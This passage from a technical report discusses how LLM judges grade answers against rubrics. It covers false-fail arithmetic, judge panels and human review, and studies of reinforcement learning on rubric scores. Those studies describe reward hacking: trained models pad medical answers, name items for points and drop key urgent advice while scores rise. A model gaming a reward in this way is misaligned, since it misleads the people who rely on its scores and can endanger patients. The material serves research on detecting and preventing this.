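Studying one chatbot's mistakes is not enough to write a complete list of dangers. The four chatbots' problematic answers overlapped only modestly, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.38, and only nine questions drew problematic answers from all four. A designer could add a catch-all gate against any advice that might harm the patient, much as MoveBench does with its redlines. This would cover dangers the designer didn't predict, but it depends more on the judge's verdict, because the judge has to know, for example, that shaking a child's head is dangerous.

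### What a wrong verdict costs

The earlier calculations for flawless answers all follow from one formula. If a judge wrongly fails each of $k$ compulsory criteria with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the chance that a faultless answer fails is

$$1 - (1 - e)^k$$

The table shows the result for a false-fail rate of 3%, and the highest rate that fails no more than 5% of faultless answers. The last column shows how much one false fail lowers a weighted sum with equal weights.

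| Compulsory criteria | Faultless answers failed at $e$ = 3% | Highest $e$ that fails at most 5% of them | Points lost to one false fail in a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% | 100 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.9% | 17 |
| 22 | 49% | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| 60 | 84% | 0.09% | 1.7 |

With a weighted sum, the average loss stays at 3 points however many criteria the rubric has. Under all-pass grading, a judge accurate enough for six criteria would need about a tenth of the error rate on each criterion to be accurate enough for 60.

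Errors often cluster, which reduces the number of faultless answers that fail. A judge that opens the wrong file may wrongly fail five criteria at once, but this affects only one answer. If false fails always occurred together, 3% of faultless answers would fail, however long the list of criteria was. Real benchmarks fall between that rate and the figures in the table.

One unreliable criterion can cause most of the wrongful failures. If the judge wrongly fails five criteria 1% of the time each and a sixth 20% of the time, 24% of faultless answers fail, mostly because of the sixth. Dropping or rewriting that criterion would help far more than slightly improving the judge.

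A gate doesn't work if the judge wrongly passes an answer on the essential criterion. If the judge overlooks the missing emergency instruction in the stroke example, Answer A scores 100% with or without the gate. Making the other criteria compulsory too wouldn't help, because Answer A meets them all.

### How accurate judges are

Heiner and colleagues tested three models as possible graders for sudo L7 by comparing them with a software engineer on 293 verdicts from five tasks. The models agreed with the engineer 85% to 86% of the time. A second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time, so by this measure the models did about as well as a person.

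That agreement may be slightly inflated, because when all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before giving their own. The three models also did not include GPT-6 Sol, which grades the public leaderboard, although the team chose GPT-6 Sol after an internal comparison that included the engineers' labels.

The remaining 15% includes false passes, vague criteria and mistakes by the engineer as well as false fails, so it can't be read as a false-fail rate. The leaderboard results suggest that false fails are rarer. With six gating criteria per task, a false-fail rate of 15% would let even a flawless agent pass only about 38% of its attempts, yet Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2%. If every one of its attempts had been faultless, that pass rate would imply a false-fail rate of about 10%. Many surely weren't, so the true rate is lower still unless the errors cluster heavily. A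 designer needs a direct measurement of false fails, like the one Vidgen and colleagues made for APEX-Agents.

Judges can also agree on separate criteria but disagree about the work as a whole. When the engineers and models chose between two attempts at the same task, GPT-6 Astra preferred the same attempt as the first engineer in only nine of 15 pairs, although it had matched that engineer on 86% of the separate verdicts. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the engineer in 14 pairs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 13, but 15 pairs are too few to rank the models.

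Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether LLM judges are more reliable on the criteria that matter most. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded reports by three research agents on 65 questions about AI. Experts had given each criterion a weight from 1 to 3.

| Weight | Verdicts | Judges agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nice to have | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2, supporting | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
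| 3, core finding | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The two judge models agreed more often on core findings than on optional extras, but no more often than on supporting points. They were compared only with each other, so both could be wrong when they agree. With about two core criteria per question, the judges would disagree about at least one of them in roughly a third of reports if their disagreements were independent.

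In 452 of the 600 cases where the two judges disagreed, Gemini passed the criterion and Sonnet failed it. If the criterion is part of a weighted sum, using Gemini as the judge raises every system's score somewhat. If it is a gate, switching from Sonnet to Gemini would probably let more reports through, even though the benchmark's written rules hadn't changed. The judges also agreed least about the core findings of the strongest agent, with a kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.64 for the weakest, so their verdicts are least reliable for the kind of system that a buyer choosing among good ones needs to assess.

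A high average accuracy can hide very low accuracy on one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini 3 Flash grade university chemistry answers that people had already marked. In one run it matched the human verdict 81.0% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 96.9% on one criterion to 15.6% on another. The criterion with the lowest agreement gave credit for a partial explanation, and the model tended to give that credit where the human grader hadn't.

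High accuracy can be misleading too. On one chemistry criterion, the model was right 93.1% of the time but did no better than chance. Nearly all students met the criterion, so a judge could score that well by passing everyone. If most answers also meet the essential criterion, a designer needs to know how many of the few failures the judge catches.

Sometimes a judge notices that an answer fails an essential criterion but doesn't treat the failure as decisive. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that one answer lacked it, then preferred that answer for its better explanation. In another, the user wanted a screenplay about a real professional quarterback. Both answers failed to meet the quarterback requirement, and the judge chose between them by counting how many criteria each had met. These are selected cases, so they don't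 show how often this happens, but they are another reason to have the judge rule on each essential criterion separately and let a program apply the gate.

### Several judges

MoveBench fails an answer when two of its three judges report a redline, but a panel can use a stricter or more lenient rule. Suppose three judges err independently, each wrongly failing 3% of answers that meet an essential criterion and wrongly passing 20% of those that don't.

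| The answer fails if | Good answers failed | Bad answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| any judge fails it | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| at least two judges fail it | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| all three judges fail it | under 0.01% | 48.8% |

When an omission could kill someone, a designer might choose the first rule and have a person recheck the failures. A majority vote makes more sense on a public leaderboard, where a false zero is the bigger worry. If the judges tend to miss the same errors, the first two rules would be less protective than these figures suggest.

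Experiments with panels have had mixed results. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on 80 invented chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Running Gemini 3 Flash several times and combining the verdicts raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, while doing the same with GPT-5.4-nano lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A panel of three different models was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. One member of the panel, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 19.4% of the time but had an equal vote, which probably lowered the panel's accuracy.

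The panel in DLawBench, made up of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, looks much better. It agreed with legal experts on 95.5% of 422 rubric items. That figure is for the panel as a whole, so it doesn't show how much better three judges were than one.

The benchmark takes the median of three judges' scores. On a yes/no criterion, this is the same as a majority vote, so one stray verdict has no effect, whereas with a mean it would change the score by a third of the points. But judges don't grade models from their own company, and when this leaves only two judges, the benchmark uses the mean of their scores. If they disagree, the model gets half the points.

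Half a point works in an average, which is how DLawBench uses it, but a gate must either pass or fail an answer. With the same judge error rates as before, requiring both remaining judges to pass an answer would fail 5.9% of good answers, about 20 times the rate for a majority of three. Requiring only one would pass 36% of bad answers, compared with 10% for a majority of three. Under either rule, models from the judges' own companies would face a different test from other models. A designer using this panel for a gate should replace the judge who drops out.

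### Unresolved verdicts and human review

The software by Rao and Callison-Burch also lets a judge return a verdict of "cannot assess", and the designer chooses whether to skip the criterion, give no credit, give partial credit or count it as failed. They usually skip it in their experiments, which is reasonable for a minor criterion. Skipping an essential one would let an answer too vague to assess keep its whole score. Counting it as failed would penalize answers that the judge merely failed to understand, so a person should assess the answer when the criterion is essential.

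Letting judges leave doubtful attempts unresolved may not be enough on its own. ShellBench's judge almost never did so, yet people overturned many of the safety fail verdicts they checked. Disagreement between judges may be a better way to find doubtful verdicts, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend human review when agreement is low. In their study of research reports, the two judges disagreed on about 73 of the 381 core verdicts. An expert could settle those in a few days, while checking all 2,793 verdicts in the study would take far longer.

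Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the judge's, unlike the engineers in the sudo L7 study. They also need to check some verdicts on which the judges agreed, including some passes. Reviewing only the failures would correct good answers that were wrongly given a zero, but it would miss an answer like Answer A if both judges had passed it.

### Control answers

Designers can also test a judge on answers whose correct verdict they already know. They can make a bad control by removing only the essential part of a good answer, such as the sentence about calling an ambulance. A good control should meet the criterion in an unusual way, like the alternative solutions that FrontierCode's maintainers wrote to test their rubrics. Heiner and colleagues do a similar check with real work, running several agents on each task many times to see whether it is solvable and whether the grades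 rank the attempts as an engineer would.

A handful of controls, which are answers known to be bad, can expose a terrible judge but are too few to show that a judge is good. A judge that misses a share $f$ of bad answers will catch all of $n$ controls with probability $(1-f)^n$. At $f$ = 3%, that probability falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 99, so a judge would have to catch 99 controls in a row before a designer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of bad answers.

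Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation, and nobody will write 99 controls for a criterion like that. A designer could pool criteria that test the same thing, such as the need to send someone to hospital, which arises in many conversations. The pooled result would still be an average, and the chemistry answers show that one criterion can fall far below it. Human review is safer for criteria too unusual to pool.

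## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

A leaderboard score that hides an essential failure misleads the people who read it. Developers also train models on rubric scores, and training on a score that hides such a failure can make it more common.

The method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and an LLM judge scores each one against the rubric. That score is the reward. A training program then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like those that beat the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the rest. The main studies of rubric rewards use a version called GRPO, in which answer $i$ has the advantage

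$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in its group. The program pushes the model harder towards answers with larger advantages.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of positive criteria, and $p_i$ is the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$. The average reward is then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

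When two criteria have the same weight, the same improvement on either one raises the score equally, however hard it is to achieve. A model can add a reminder to drink fluids to almost any medical answer, but deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not have. Adding the reminder is therefore a much easier way to raise the score.

Comparing answers within a group makes the problem worse. If all eight answers in a group miss a criterion, all eight rewards fall by the same amount and the advantages don't change. If a model makes the right decision in only 2% of its answers, 85% of groups will contain no answer that makes it. If the model mentions fluids in half its answers, 99% of groups will contain some answers that mention them and some that don't, so training can reinforce the mention almost every time.

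### Rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Larger models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

The researchers compared two ways of scoring an answer against a rubric. In the first, GPT-4o mini judged each criterion separately and a program added up the verdicts, using weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Under the first method, one essential criterion is worth about 18% of the points in a typical medical rubric, so an answer that misses it can still earn about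 82% of the reward.

Training on the single mark gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a mark the judge gave without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle.

A model trained on the essential criteria alone scored 34.9% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% for a model trained on full rubrics. This is evidence against discarding the lesser criteria. But the full HealthBench score also adds points for breadth, so it favours models trained for breadth, and a higher score doesn't show that a model makes more of the urgent decisions correctly.

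### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured breadth and urgent decisions separately. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps, using a weighted sum of roughly 30 criteria per prompt as the reward. They then tested the model's "coverage" (its full HealthBench score) and "appropriateness" (its score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which were not used in training). DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both tests, and a model from another company judged the training answers.

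For the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the training had worked. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B training and tested the model along the way, more than half of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps.

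Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One is that an emergency referral must not be so wordy or unclear that it could distract the user from seeking care. The other is that the model must either ask for the missing details or say what to do in each likely situation.

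Two judges given no rubric also chose the untrained model's answers more often. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time.

Before training began, the reward already gave more credit for naming a relevant item than for including the key recommendation. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, made one kind of edit at a time and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unjustified high-risk test added 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation subtracted 0.9. Those two changes are indistinguishable from noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points. A model could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more relevant item and gain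 more than six points.

### Changing only the aggregation rule

Wordiness explains little of the drop in appropriateness. When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely moved, at 27.1. A penalty for drifting away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. The medical material didn't cause the drop either. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers from the same collection of data, appropriateness rose to 66.3.

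They also tried better weights, which defenders of weighted scores usually propose. They tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. This is evidence against moderate reweighting, but it doesn't test weights large enough to act as a gate. If all criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would end up with about 38% of the points, split among roughly four criteria per prompt.

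Changing how the criteria were combined into a score helped more. One version kept the wording of every criterion but sorted the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. Another kept the original list and had the judge give one overall score. A third, called ProRubric, rewrote each group as a short paragraph ending in a "failure clause", which names a fault that makes the answer fail that group regardless of what else it contains.

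| Reward used to train the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Whole rubric rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

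Grouping changes which improvements pay. If group $k$ has a share $W_k$ of the points and its criteria are independent, a small rise in $p_i$ raises the average reward at the rate

$$W_k \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $j$ runs over the other criteria in the group. Suppose a model meets two criteria in a group 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. Raising the third by 10 percentage points makes the whole group 8.1 points more likely to pass, while the same rise in one of the easy criteria adds only 1.8. Under an equally weighted sum, both would pay the same.

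The edit test shows part of this effect. When the original criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the score. With the failure clauses, adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points with the grouped criteria and 2.2 with the failure clauses, probably because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group and had no points left to lose there.

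Passing some groups of criteria can also make up for failing another. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points, and the first covers sending the user to urgent care. An answer that fails that group and passes the others still earns 75% of the reward. An answer that sends the user to hospital but leaves out the advice not to eat or drink also fails the first group, so a minor omission can lose as many points as the essential one.

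These results support changing the aggregation rule more than using strict gates. Giving partial credit within groups worked as well as requiring every criterion, and so did using a single overall score. Every trained version scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness, though the untrained model had the lowest coverage.

The results differed in other subjects. The researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as answering the main question first and leaving out unhelpful material. Training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them into groups recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, so a model can't meet them just by naming something,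 but it can still earn points by adding correct material that nobody requested.

The evidence also comes from LLM judges rather than clinicians. On the consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (balanced accuracy of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.65 among physicians). GPT-5.6-luna ranked the training methods in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though it put the grouped original criteria slightly ahead of ProRubric. On whole science answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained model's longer answers, but GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's.

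### Judge errors and missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same reversal but explained it differently. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference panel.

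Before training, they compared five possible judges with the panel's majority verdict on the model's answers. The table gives errors as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Training judge | False passes, medicine | False fails, medicine | False passes, science | False fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
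| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for their training, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to pass, by weight, were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

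Training favours whatever earns points, including answers the judge passes by mistake, so most of the new credit a model gains during training can be undeserved even when the judge's false-pass rate is 10%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

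The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved passes by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The two judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Grouping criteria under one joint verdict risks more mistakes of the first kind, because the group becomes a criterion with several requirements. Giving each criterion its own verdict would reduce that risk.

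Better judging didn't solve the whole problem. On medical prompts, panel members preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong judge 85.8% of the time when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

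Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics left out too many possible faults. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that require an answer to contain something, and only 9% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or forbid something. During training, answers came to meet more of the first kind (from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the second (from 51.6% to 49.6%). The researchers note that these are correlations, and they trained each configuration only once.

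In both studies, training on a summed rubric score produced longer, more complete answers that judges without a rubric often liked less. The studies differ on the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sum throughout, so their experiment can't show whether the sum or the missing criteria made the answers less appealing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the criteria the same and recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness just by grouping them, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation.

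Compensation doesn't explain all of the loss either. When the whole rubric was rewritten as one group, the scoring rules didn't let any listed criterion make up for another, yet appropriateness reached only 36.9. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to adding up points across groups, but that can't be the reason here, because there was only one group. The judge may have been lenient when many requirements had to be met together, or the rubric may have lacked something important.

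Another of their experiments supports the second possibility. They added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the model to answer what the user asked, stay on topic and suit the person asking. With the sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as it had with grouping. With ProRubric it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the held-out test and accounted for between a sixth and a third of the points, so this comes close to training on the test itself. But the two remedies together did better than either alone, which suggests that each explanation is partly right.

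### Remedies and their measured effects

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, still add up the criterion scores but make the total less predictable. At each training step, they remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer in a group so that the rewards stay comparable. They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much.

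Without dropout, the 8B medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's average score was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% when dropout removed half the criteria. In science, the corresponding averages were 50.4% and 57.4%.

These gains are useful, but stopping training at the right time would have helped more. The science model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average with dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that peak that takes little compute. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. While training is helping, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four main runs, this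 measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score, whereas the weak judges' scores rose almost to the end of training.

Dropout, which randomly removes criteria at each training step, doesn't make an essential criterion decisive, because the criteria keep the same relative value on average. If half of them are removed at each step, an essential one is missing half the time. A developer could exempt it from removal, but its score would still be added to the others, so points from other criteria could offset a failure on it.

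*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* goes further with a mask that cancels the reward for content when an answer fails an essential criterion. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about images. Across 15 benchmarks, their method's average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when they rewarded only a correct final answer, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the judge worked and how scores were scaled. The researchers did not test the mask alone, so its share of the gain is unknown.

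The judge's accuracy matters for any gate. In the researchers' tests, it was right on 95.0% of criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. It gave undeserved credit 11.5% of the time when an answer discussed the problem without reaching a conclusion, and 18.0% of the time when the researchers had designed the answer to fool it.

In one case, the question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. An LLM judge gave full credit to an answer that described "the main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler. The researchers' own method, in which a model extracts the stated answer and a program compares it with the correct one, gave it zero. This method works well when the essential criterion has a fixed answer, but less well for a criterion such as expressing enough urgency.

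*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto. An answer that commits a listed pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the image, loses credit for its final answer and every other criterion. Training with rubrics gave an average score of 68.04 on four tests of general and academic knowledge, compared with 66.25 when only the final answer was rewarded. The paper doesn't isolate the veto's effect either. Like MoveBench's redlines, the veto penalizes harmful content but not omissions.

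*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes another remedy, by Lv and colleagues, for what they call "false credit propagation", in which an answer earns points for a step despite missing that step's prerequisite. In the melanoma case from NOHARM, for example, a slower drip should earn points only if giving the infusion is the right decision. Lv and colleagues record these dependencies in a graph and withhold points for any step whose prerequisites the answer hasn't met. This fits the problem more closely than a gate on the whole score, but someone has to work out the dependencies for each rubric. ProRubric avoids that work by grouping a plain list of criteria, but its designers didn't test the two methods against each other.

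### When every answer gets the same reward

Strict gates cause a problem in training that they don't cause on a leaderboard. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The table shows how often a whole group gets the same result when the reward is pass or fail and each answer passes independently with the same probability.

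| Chance that one answer passes | Groups of 8 with identical rewards | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

Requiring answers to pass every criterion in a long rubric soon leads to the top of this table. A model that independently meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time passes them all only 4% of the time. When ProRubric treated the whole rubric as one pass/fail group of criteria, all the answers in a group received the same reward in 63% to 66% of cases. The model's appropriateness didn't fall, but its coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups of criteria.

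A gate that multiplies a weighted sum loses less of the training signal. Answers that pass the gate can still score differently on their other merits, so the model learns nothing from a prompt only when every answer fails the gate or all the totals tie. A plain sum would still give eight failing answers different scores, but those differences aren't always useful. If none of eight replies to a stroke patient mentions an ambulance, the most thorough one scores highest, and training pushes the model to write more replies like it. Learning nothing from that prompt may be better. A cap has the same problem, because failures that score below it keep their different scores.

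Partial credit can help when the model rarely passes. In *V-Rubrics*, the starting model failed all eight attempts on 36% of the training prompts. Rewarding only the final answer would initially teach it nothing on those prompts, but scoring separate criteria can still show which wrong answer came closest. Partial credit within ProRubric's groups did no measurable harm to appropriateness, so a developer can keep it without going back to adding all the criteria into one score.

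A judge's confidence also carries information that a yes/no verdict discards. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested how often a judge correctly ranked a group of answers by how many criteria each actually met. With a small judge, Mistral-7B, adding up yes/no verdicts ranked only 31% of the groups correctly, partly because many totals tied. Adding up the judge's confidence in each verdict raised this to 75%. But with confidence scores, a criterion on which the judge tends to be very sure has more influence on the total than its weight suggests.

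Developers can also filter the training prompts. In the work that introduced the essential-criterion mask, the starting model answered every prompt eight times, and a prompt was kept only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. This removes prompts the model already handles but keeps those it always fails. For prompts it always fails, a developer could first train the model to imitate good answers until it sometimes passes, then switch on the gate.

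Judge errors also do more harm when passes are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's answers truly meet the essential criterion, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of the rest. About 83% of the answers that pass will be false passes. If one answer in a group of eight passes and the other seven get zero, the passing answer has an advantage of about 2.6. In a group where half the answers pass with equal scores, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. Training therefore pushes hardest towards the rare answer that passes, even when it passed only because the judge erred.
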